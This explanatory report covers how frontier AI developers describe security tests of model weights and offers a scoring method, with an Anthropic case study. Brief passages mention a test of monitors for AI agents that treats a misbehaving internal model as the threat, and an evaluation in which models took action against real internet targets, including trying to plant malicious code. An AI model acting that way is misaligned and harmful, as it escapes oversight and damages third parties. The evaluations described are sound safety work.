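# What frontier AI developers publish about security tests of their own systems, and how to check it

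## Model weights, security tests and the documents that describe them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, many of them have published policies on severe risks, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. Several developers state in these policies, in the documents that accompany new models and on their security pages that outside experts test the systems where they store their models. These statements range from naming the type of test and its target to just using the word "red-teaming", which covers two quite different activities.

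### Why the weights matter most

A frontier AI model consists mainly of numbers called *model weights*, enough to fill terabytes of storage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve the most protection. It draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts. The weights are the product of all the expensive steps in AI development. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival who wanted to rebuild either model without stealing it would also need the data and the know-how. Someone who steals the weights still needs computing power to run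 the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals trained into it, but further training can remove them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and notes that all measures against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights in its own possession. A developer also can't recall a leaked copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about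 a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The size of model weights gives defenders one advantage. Copying terabytes leaves traces, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore examines the methods and know-how behind the models, which sit in code, messages and people's memories. A test of the weight store provides little evidence about how secure those methods and know-how are. Such a test is also irrelevant for a model whose weights the developer has already released to the public, since guarding particular copies then has no value.

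RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, phishing, a compromised supplier, bribery and armed break-in. Strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another, so the scope of a test matters as much as its result.

### Five ways of checking security

In a *penetration test*, a team looks for weaknesses it can exploit in an agreed set of systems, within an agreed time. According to *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, the evaluators mimic real attacks, and most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. Suppose a developer hires a firm for two weeks to attack the login system in front of its weight servers, and the firm does not get in. The result shows that these people found no way through that login system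 with the time and access they had, though one may still exist. The test did not cover the developer's offices, its suppliers or a forgotten second copy of the weights on a research server. Such limits are part of the method. Under the US government's control on the subject, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a test measures resistance within set constraints of time, resources and skills.

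A report of no findings also deserves some suspicion because, according to RAND, penetration tests regularly find weaknesses. Readers learn more when a report says what kinds of problems the testing firm found and whether the developer has fixed them.

In a *red-team exercise*, the attackers, or red team, start with a goal, such as copying a dummy file out of the weight store. They may use any route the rules allow, including a phishing email or a visit to the office, while most of the security staff know nothing about the exercise. NIST's *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Canada's version of the same control, in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, adds that the exercise examines whether the organisation can defend itself effectively. If the red team fails, the developer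 knows that its defences stopped or caught this particular attack from start to finish, which a penetration test of one system cannot show. How much this shows about other attacks depends on whom the team imitated. Stopping a team that spent a month imitating a criminal gang is weak evidence that the defences would stop an intelligence service, and stopping a team that started outside the company with no inside help is weak evidence that they would stop a dishonest employee.

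In a *security audit*, the auditor compares what the developer does with a written list of requirements, usually on a sample. For example, the auditor might check whether two people approved each of a set of changes, or whether certain former employees lost their accounts. An audit need not involve any attack. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, as METR quotes it, Anthropic planned a sampling-based audit of whether its controls work and listed independent testing by expert red-teamers as a separate item. A clean audit shows that the sampled controls existed and operated as described during the period audited, but not that the list contained the right controls or that a skilled attacker could not get around them.

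*Certification* is an audit against a published standard, after which an accredited body issues a certificate. The certificate attests conformity with that standard within a stated scope, so the first thing to check is which standard it is. As of July 23, 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as its example of an external certification. That standard concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certificate for it is not evidence that anyone tried to break into a server.

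A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Its strength is that many different kinds of people can look for them. But they normally start with no inside access and choose their own targets within the programme's rules, so parts of a system can go unexamined for years. If a programme receives few reports, the system may be sound, but the rewards may also be too low or the machines most worth testing may be excluded.

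### Infrastructure tests and model tests

In an *infrastructure test*, testers attack the company's networks, accounts, devices, cloud systems or buildings. A tester might trick an engineer into giving up a password and then try to copy the weights. In a *model test*, testers try to make the model itself behave harmfully, for example by prompting a chatbot repeatedly until it explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Even repeated success in a model test may reveal nothing about whether the weights are safe from theft, and an infrastructure tester may never use the model.

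Both groups of testers call their work red-teaming. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes "red team testing" by internal and external teams for deception, jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals) and misuse such as fraud, so these are model tests. A separate item further down covers independent assessors who evaluate the company's cybersecurity measures. Microsoft, in the framework that METR quotes, uses "security red teaming" to mean simulating attackers who want to steal the weights, which is an infrastructure test. The term "bug bounty" is also ambiguous. Anthropic runs bounty programmes through the platform HackerOne both for ordinary security flaws and for flaws in its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use.

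A few tests fall in between. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* describes how a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The target was company infrastructure, but the threat was a misbehaving model inside the company, not an outside attacker. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask what would have counted as success for the tester.

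### RAND's security levels

Developers often describe their security by the kind of attacker it should withstand, and several cite a scale from RAND. The scale has five levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column lists the tests RAND expects at each level.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop | Tests expected |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Yearly review by the developer's own security team |
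| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation; bug bounty |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Continuing penetration tests, buildings included; an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Manual and automated attempts to copy out the weights; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
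| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A proactive search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND also states that the levels are neither a standard nor a compliance regime, and it does not certify anyone against them. A developer that claims SL3 is therefore assessing its own security, unless it names someone else who checked. The experts whom RAND interviewed agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the top state operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first formal text for the highest level, takes its name from RAND's report. Outsiders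 can mostly only guess which levels the companies have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that none of this is public.

### Where the statements appear

The same claim about testing is more credible in some documents than in others, mainly because the documents differ in who can change the text and who else has looked at it.

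| Document | Who writes it | How often it changes | Approval from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: policy on severe risks, with the security promised at each level of model capability | The developer | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review at least yearly, Microsoft a discussion every six months | None required |
| System card: report on a new model's tests and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with results from outside evaluators | A new one with each major release | None |
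| Risk report: argument about how risky the models are, given the safeguards | Anthropic | Every three to six months | Outside reviewers comment but do not approve |
| Security page | The developer | At any time | None |
| Trust portal: collection of certificates and audit documents | The developer runs it; auditors write some of the contents | As new audits finish | Auditors answer for their own documents |
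| Legally required framework | The developer | California requires a yearly review | None before publication |

Companies approve their own safety frameworks. Among the policies that METR compares, Anthropic's gave the decision to the board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews changes and makes a recommendation. Two smaller developers come closest to an outside check, though each still makes the final decision itself. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promises an annual external review of its framework, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promises to get advice from outside experts before its board raises certain thresholds.

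Risk reports come closer to independent scrutiny. Anthropic shares them with its board and the Trust and submits them for outside review. METR has published several such reviews, but each covers a particular section and appears after the report. Its review of the automated research section of the February 2026 report came out in May. The sections METR lists there concern automated research and model behaviour in high-stakes settings, so its reviews do not verify what a report says elsewhere about penetration tests.

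A system card describes the situation at release, and it usually stays the same even if the developer later changes its testers or its security. A developer can rewrite a security page at any time and leave no earlier version for comparison, so a reader who relies on one should keep a dated copy.

The legally required framework is the newest of these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Anthropic meets this requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Anyone checking a quotation from "Anthropic's framework" therefore needs to know which of the two it comes from.

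### How many developers have a framework, and what they promise

METR published the latest edition of its comparison in December 2025, and its list of updates, which runs into November 2026, contains no newer one. The comparison covers twelve companies with a published safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies have agreed to publish one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the other eight. Six had published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

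Eleven of the twelve frameworks include a promise about the security of model weights. The exception is the framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company. Some promises specify a type of attacker. xAI writes that its security is sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor, and Microsoft promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models it rates as high-risk. Google DeepMind recommends security levels in line with RAND's, from 2 to 4 depending on what a model can do, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. Amazon and Cohere list measures such as encryption and hardware login keys. NVIDIA writes only that it will at first restrict access to essential staff and have rigorous security protocols in place.

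In principle, a reader can check the first kind of promise against a test, because it specifies which attackers the defences should stop. It is much harder to say what test result would contradict NVIDIA's promise.

Developers promise outside testing less often than they promise security. In the passages on weight security that METR quotes, Anthropic expected periodic independent tests by recognised red-teamers. Microsoft includes third parties in its red-teaming "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to Microsoft. Cohere lists penetration tests and bug bounties without saying who carries out the tests. However, METR prints only excerpts and cuts OpenAI's list of practices down to headings such as "Auditing and Transparency", so a policy may contain promises that are missing from METR's comparison. The Anthropic passage comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the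 company issued a revised policy in February 2026.

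## How to grade a statement about security testing

A developer's public statement about outside testing is often a single sentence. A reader can judge how informative it is in three steps. The first is to decide whether the statement concerns the company's infrastructure or the model. The second is to decide whether the developer is reporting a past test, describing a standing practice or announcing a plan. The third is to score the statement for detail on seven items. Scoring comes last because a reader who skips the first step may mistake a detailed account of chatbot testing for evidence about the security of the model's weights, and one who skips the second may give credit for a test that nobody has carried out.

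### Step one: infrastructure or model

The words for the thing under attack help show whether a statement is about infrastructure or the model. "Weights", "network", "laptop", "phishing" and "employee account" indicate infrastructure, while "jailbreak", "classifier", "refusal" and "harmful request" indicate the model. "Security", "safeguards", "adversarial testing" and "red-teaming" don't show which was tested, because developers use them for both.

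This ambiguity dates back to at least 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published that year, describes red-teaming as a way to increase "the safety and security of systems" and welcomes White House commitments to internal and external security testing, but the post is about probing AI models for abilities relevant to national security. Even "external security testing" may therefore mean that outsiders questioned a chatbot.

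A more recent case is "World-class internal red-teaming", a goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of dated safety goals. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 and marked it complete in October. The full wording, in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), calls for an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the company's classifier guards, the programs that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. A reader who saw only the title and status could easily think the goal was to have an elite team break into Anthropic's own network. The explanation also mentions staying ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors", a phrase that usually appears in discussions of weight theft, but here it refers to attackers trying to get around the filters on a model's answers. Protecting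 the weights is a separate goal with a target date of July 1, 2027, which the October update left open.

In the archive of former goals, Anthropic also promised to "red-team" its alignment arguments, meaning its reasons for believing that its models behave as intended. It did this partly by running its assessment methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether the methods would catch them. This again tested models and the methods for judging them, so it doesn't show whether a thief could reach a server.

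Tests of a model's hacking ability are harder to classify because they are described in terms of infrastructure. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models between July 25 and 28, 2026. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets on the internet, including an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. This was a model test, because the institute was finding out what the models would do. It provides no evidence about the defences around Anthropic's weights, even though the account mentions networks, accounts and a supply-chain attack.

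Anthropic's two bug bounties cover different things. Under the rules Anthropic issued on May 7, 2026, its security bounty covers flaws in "our infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get forbidden answers from a model whatever the question. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes both programmes in a single sentence. A reader should grade the two halves of such a sentence separately.

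If a document doesn't show what the testers attacked, it is safest to mark the statement "unclear" and not count it as evidence about infrastructure until another document does.

### Step two: past test, standing practice or plan

This step usually depends on the verb. "We tested" or "a firm tested" describes a completed event. "We engage", "we conduct" and "we work with" describe an ongoing practice, and can stay on a website for years after the last test without becoming obviously false. "We will" and "we aim to" describe a plan. Qualifiers such as Microsoft's "where appropriate" weaken any of these statements.

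A statement about a planned test can include a precise target, a named firm and a date, but it cannot include findings or repairs, which limits its score. A statement about a standing practice earns points for findings and repairs only if the developer adds what the tests have found so far.

When a developer reports that it has carried out a plan, a reader can check the report against the plan's original wording. For Anthropic's red-teaming goal, the archive preserves the February text next to the October update. According to the update, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison covered eight bounty questions on each of three generations of classifier, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It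 took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is a detailed report of a past test, and it is narrower than the plan. The February plan focused on chemical and biological weapons, while the published comparison covers only the biological classifiers. The goal was about the findings "in aggregate", but a comparison with the best submission for each pair doesn't show how many different jailbreaks each side found. Anthropic judged that it had met the goal, and it says it will publish a longer post. None of this suggests that the result is wrong, but it shows why a reader who sees "completed" should check the original promise.

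### Step three: the specificity score

The specificity score is a home-made scale that auditors don't recognize. It has seven items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 14. A statement gets 0 on an item if the developer leaves it out, 1 if the developer mentions it in general terms, and 2 if the developer gives enough detail for an outsider to check it.

| Item | Worth 1 point | Worth 2 points |
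|---|---|---|
| What was tested | "Our systems" | The servers that store the weights and the login system in front of them |
| Who tested | "Independent experts" | A named firm, or a named team inside the company |
| What access they started with | "Some inside knowledge" | An ordinary engineer's account and laptop, without administrator rights |
| What attacker they imitated | "Sophisticated attackers" | An employee whom a criminal group pays to copy the weights |
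| When and how often | "Regularly" | Twice a year, most recently from March 2 to 20, 2026 |
| What they found | "Areas for improvement" | One route to a weight server, and how long the staff took to notice |
| What the developer did about it | "We addressed the findings" | Closed the route on a stated date, after which the firm tried it again |

A statement has "enough detail to check" if some particular person or document could show it to be false, even if the public cannot check it today. If the statement names the firm that did the testing, that firm can deny that it did the work. If it says a test took place in March, a regulator can ask for the report, and a former employee would know whether the test happened. A statement that tests happen "regularly" is too vague to be refuted in this way.

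A single statement often earns different grades for different items. The blogger's summary of the August 2026 risk report describes a METR staff member's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems. It gives the tester's organisation, the length of the test and the months (February and March), so those items get full marks. It also reports "several novel vulnerabilities", some of which Anthropic has since fixed, which earns 1 point for the findings and 1 for the repairs. An outsider knows that some are still open, but not how serious any of the vulnerabilities are.

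Several ideas behind the scale appear earlier in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), which grades safety claims of every kind. Samadi rates eight categories from 0 to 4 and weights them, so that safeguards and remaining risk count for 18 points out of 100 and the scope of the claim for 10. He stresses that the result measures the quality of the documentation, not the safety of the model. The specificity score has the same limit. It is cruder and uses equal weights because it covers one kind of claim and readers should be able to apply it in a few minutes.

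Samadi gives partial credit for a redacted passage when the document explains what the developer has withheld and why, and when enough structure remains for a reader to assess the claim. A stricter rule is better for security tests. A redacted item gets 0 unless the surrounding text reveals the fact in general terms, in which case it gets 1. For example, according to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security in which the company lists ten controls, such as approval by two people for access to the weights, and has blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Readers can tell that most of the controls have limits, but not which ones. The list would also score 0 by itself because it describes controls, not tests.

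A developer may spread the details of one test over several documents. The reader can combine them only if they clearly concern the same test. For example, if a security page names a testing firm and a system card gives a test date, the reader cannot conclude from these alone that the firm ran a test on that date.

### A worked example

The statement "We regularly engage leading third-party experts to test our security" is invented but typical. Step one is inconclusive because "security" can refer to either kind of test. Assuming the sentence appears on a page about servers and employee accounts, it probably refers to infrastructure. "Engage" indicates a standing practice. The statement scores 3, with 1 point each for "our security", "third-party experts" and "regularly". "Leading" adds nothing to the score, and neither would "rigorous", "extensive" or "world-class".

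The table below raises the score one change at a time. Tern & Lowe is an invented security firm.

| Change to the statement | Item it improves | New total |
|---|---|---|
| "Our security" becomes "the servers that store our model weights" | What was tested, from 1 to 2 | 4 |
| "Leading third-party experts" becomes "Tern & Lowe" | Who tested, from 1 to 2 | 5 |
| "Regularly" becomes "every six months, most recently from March 2 to 20, 2026" | When and how often, from 1 to 2 | 6 |
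| The developer adds that the team started with an ordinary engineer's laptop and account | Access, from 0 to 2 | 8 |
| The developer adds that the team played an employee whom a criminal group pays to copy the weights | Attacker, from 0 to 2 | 10 |
| The developer adds that the team reached one server through a forgotten account, and that staff noticed after four days | Findings, from 0 to 2 | 12 |
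| The developer adds that it deleted the account on March 23, and that Tern & Lowe confirmed in May that the route was closed | Repairs, from 0 to 2 | 14 |

The finished version reads as follows.

> Every six months, Tern & Lowe tests the servers that store our model weights. In the most recent test, from March 2 to 20, 2026, its team played an employee paid by a criminal group to copy the weights, starting with an ordinary engineer's laptop and account. The team reached one server through a forgotten account, and our staff noticed after four days. We deleted the account on March 23, and Tern & Lowe confirmed in May that the route was closed.

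The first three changes replace general words with specific ones. The next two, on access and the attacker, help the reader more because they show what a successful defence would have meant. At 10 points, a reader knows what the test could reveal but not how it went. The last two changes make the developer look worse because they reveal that someone got in, but they also show that staff can detect an insider within days and that this hole has been closed.

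A developer that fears helping attackers can still publish a statement that scores between 3 and 14. It could write: "In March 2026, an outside firm spent three weeks trying to reach the servers that store our weights from an ordinary employee's account. It found serious weaknesses, and we have fixed them." This statement gets 2 points each for the target, the starting access and the date. It gets 1 point each for mentioning an outside firm without naming it, implying that the simulated attacker is an insider, describing the weaknesses as serious, and saying they were fixed. The total is 10, and an attacker learns almost nothing from the statement about how to get in.

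The invented sentence is close to real ones. In a 2025 archive of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic wrote that it engages "independent assessors" to evaluate how well its security controls work and takes part in outside testing schemes "periodically". This statement also describes a standing practice and scores 3. Unlike the invented sentence, it refers readers to documents in the company's Trust Center, where they can look for the missing items.

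### How precise developers can be about model tests

Developers can publish far more than this about tests of their models. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains the protections the company introduced in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. It includes the results of a public challenge in which people tried to get past the classifiers on eight questions. Of the 339 participants who got past them on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four needed an average of 50 hours each, and that none needed less than 33.

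The company also published figures on later versions of the classifiers. On a set of attacks from earlier bounty testing, the version it was preparing to release scored 98.3 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for its predecessor. It reported bounty payments of $1,500 to $26,000 and calculated that the top payment comes to $520 an hour if a good jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours. It then listed reasons to distrust its own evidence. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and set to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

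The account of the public challenge scores about 10 points on the seven items. It earns 2 points each for identifying the classifiers under test, describing the access participants had (including feedback from an automated grader), and giving exact results. It covers the other four items in general terms. For instance, it describes the classifiers as "earlier" versions but gives no date for the challenge. It also omits the number of participants, so a reader can work out that about 1 per cent of those who passed the first question finished, but not what share of all participants did.

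The same document also discusses theft of the model's weights, which accounts for two of the seven ways Anthropic considers that someone could get lasting help from a model. The company believes that theft would be "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers" because of its security controls. The passage mentions no test, tester or result, so it scores 0. The document deals with safeguards on a model in use, and Anthropic refers readers to a companion report that also covers security. But the document's argument that weapon-makers will not get lasting help relies on both the safeguards and the security controls, and it includes test results only for the safeguards.

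In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the version under which the company wrote the 2025 report. The policy, at version 3.4 since July, relies on the roadmap, periodic risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. In the first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic put its "notable security controls" in an appendix. The classifiers have also changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 conference paper on a successor that needs less compute, still reports its results precisely. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

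### How the score can mislead

A precise statement can describe a narrow test. The rules of Anthropic's security bounty are exact about scope. They exclude physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, phishing and other social engineering, and the hijacking of software dependencies, so the bounty leaves out several of the routes to model weights that RAND lists. Participants also may not exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists, or keep any data. These rules are sensible for a programme open to strangers, but they mean that no participant can show whether a complete theft would succeed or whether staff would notice one.

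A precise statement about a safeguard can also leave out where the safeguard is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to the blogger's reading of the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons were switched off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate the model's answers. That covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting also stopped any record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious matter in the risk report. The test figures of 339 people and four successes had been public since May 2025, in a document where Anthropic also wrote that it expected periods without working output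 classifiers to be rare. Readers could not have learned of the gap from those figures, because the testers attacked classifiers that were switched on.

A low score means the public knows little about the test, and the developer's security may still be strong. A developer might hire former intelligence officers for six months, give them its source code and access to its buildings, fix everything they found and then publish the three-point sentence from the worked example. Another developer might publish the same sentence after a two-day automated scan. Both score 3 because the public knows equally little in each case. People inside a company may know much more. For example, Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic, 2026). A low score is therefore a reason to ask the developer for the missing items,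 and how it answers can be more informative than the original sentence.

The score also doesn't measure whether a statement is true. The finished statement about Tern & Lowe scores 14 even though it is entirely fictional. Samadi therefore labels confidence in the evidence separately. Confidence is high only if the methods are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or repeated the work, and low if the claim rests mainly on redacted, future or unspecified evidence. For infrastructure tests, a reader can write next to the score who else, if anyone, has confirmed the statement, such as the testing firm, an auditor or a regulator.

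Developers also choose which tests to describe. A company that ran ten tests could publish a full account of the one that went well and score 14 for it. The item on frequency offers some protection, because if a developer states that it runs a test every six months but has published the results of only one, the reader knows how many others to ask about.

Two statements can have the same total and give very different information. One developer names the systems, the firm, the starting access and the dates, but reveals nothing about the attacker, the findings or the repairs. In the order of the table, it scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. Another is vague about the target, the testers, their access and the timing, omits the attacker, and describes the findings and repairs in full. It scores 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, which is also 8. Readers can judge how difficult the first test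 was but don't know its outcome, while the second test found holes that have since been closed, but its difficulty is unknown. It is therefore better to record all seven scores than the total alone. A difference of a point or two between developers should carry no weight, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a phrase deserves 1 or 2.

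## What Anthropic says about tests of its own security

Anthropic has written about outside tests of its security since at least October 2024, but it now says less about them in its main policy documents than it did then. Over the same period, it has become more open about which attackers it can't stop.

Anthropic's documents use the term *AI Safety Level*, or ASL, for a set of protections that the company applies to models of a certain capability. At ASL-3, the Deployment Standard protects against misuse of a model through Anthropic's products, and the Security Standard protects against theft of its weights. Anthropic activated both as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out.

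### A plan to test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the Security Standard, which has four criteria: an analysis of the threats, controls in line with industry frameworks, audits, and equivalent protection wherever partners host the models. Under the audit criterion, which covers testing, Anthropic was to develop plans for auditing its security programme. It expected the audits to include "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by expert red-teamers renowned in the industry and recognised in competitions. This wording probably dates from version 2.0 of October 2024, since Anthropic describes versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor revisions of other passages.

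Anthropic could meet the criterion for theft with only a plan, before anyone had carried out a test attack. The Deployment Standard in the same document, which covers misuse, is stricter because it requires Anthropic to carry out red-teaming that shows realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model.

When version 2.0 came out, Anthropic's policy page also listed the security controls the company was planning for ASL-3, in descriptions it called "non-binding". The list was more specific than the binding text, which described the testers but not the attacks they might simulate. Anthropic planned to have a range of outside red teams and penetration testers simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. It also planned to red-team its physical security and to use fake model weights as bait for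 intruders.

The 2024 wording can be criticized for leaving Anthropic to judge its own compliance. Phrases such as "make a compelling case" and "highly protected" have no fixed meaning, so an outsider can't easily show that the company has fallen short. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards met the standard. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the policy did not require either to agree.

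Anthropic gave two reasons for writing in general terms. The first was the need to protect sensitive details about its security. The second was its experience in its first year under the policy, when it finished one round of model evaluations three days late and replaced placeholder tasks that the old text could be read as requiring. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. Both reasons justify general wording better for security controls than for security tests. A rule requiring a particular technical measure may be out of date in a year, but a promise to publish the date of the last outside test will not be, and that date is of little use to an attacker.

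### Which attackers the tests had to imitate

The Security Standard promises that Anthropic will be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees (with some exceptions), and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes some of the most capable attackers, namely state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can attack through previously unreported flaws.

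Version 2.2 explains that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. This is partly convincing for weapons, since a state weapons programme already employs experts and the ASL-3 threshold concerns people with basic training. Anthropic expected to need a stronger ASL-4 standard for models that could substantially help state programmes. But the explanation does not address the possibilities that a government might want stolen weights for espionage or to catch up with a commercial rival, or that it could lose its copy to someone else.

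The exclusion of insiders is more awkward, and Anthropic widened it eight days before activating the standard. The only announced change in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, was to a footnote. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes every insider whom a state has compromised and every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

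On May 14, the standard stopped covering theft of the weights by, for example, a researcher who is allowed to request an hour's access to them and is bribed by a criminal gang. It still covered theft by an employee with no route to the systems that hold the weights. The definition of an insider depends on access, and Claude runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service. If the cloud providers' administrators count as insiders, the exclusion also applies to people Anthropic doesn't employ.

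Anthropic called the change minor and said it would keep strengthening its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. It also still requires a second person's approval for anyone who wants access to the weights, a control aimed at these same people. The timing is harder to defend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher than it is, especially when a pending event prompts the change. He was writing about the policy's capability thresholds, but his point also applies to the footnote, which Anthropic rewrote in the week before it had to meet the standard.

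Despite the similar names, a developer can meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders and calls for an elite outside red team, whereas ASL-3 leaves out the insiders closest to the weights.

Anthropic never promised to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a red team's success in reaching the model weights while simulating one would not contradict the company's claim.

### The activation report and its score

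Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the company's fullest public account of the standard. It mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes several in some detail. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying several terabytes would take a thief a long time. Another requires anyone who asks for access to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. Anthropic reports that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent its policy called for.

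It also lists six routes of attack, including employees' laptops, software suppliers, office break-ins and misconfigured cloud servers, but Anthropic doesn't say which of them its testers tried. The passages about testing are short, and the table scores them together with the two earlier plans on the seven items of the specificity score.

| Statement | Kind | Target | Tester | Access | Attacker | Timing | Findings | Repairs | Total |
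|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 list: outside experts simulate insider and supplier attacks | Plan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy 2.2: periodic, independent tests by renowned red-teamers | Plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Activation report: red-team exercises | Past test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation report: third-party audits of the initial design | Past audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
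| Activation report: regular work with penetration testers and red-teamers | Standing practice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The October 2024 list gets one point for the attacker criterion because it mentions insiders, and another for the access criterion because insiders by definition start with some access.

The red-team exercises get the lowest score. Anthropic writes that it used them "to simulate attacks and discover control oversights", which gives their purpose and, in general terms, their target. Anthropic doesn't say whether the attackers came from outside the company or whether the exercises uncovered any oversights.

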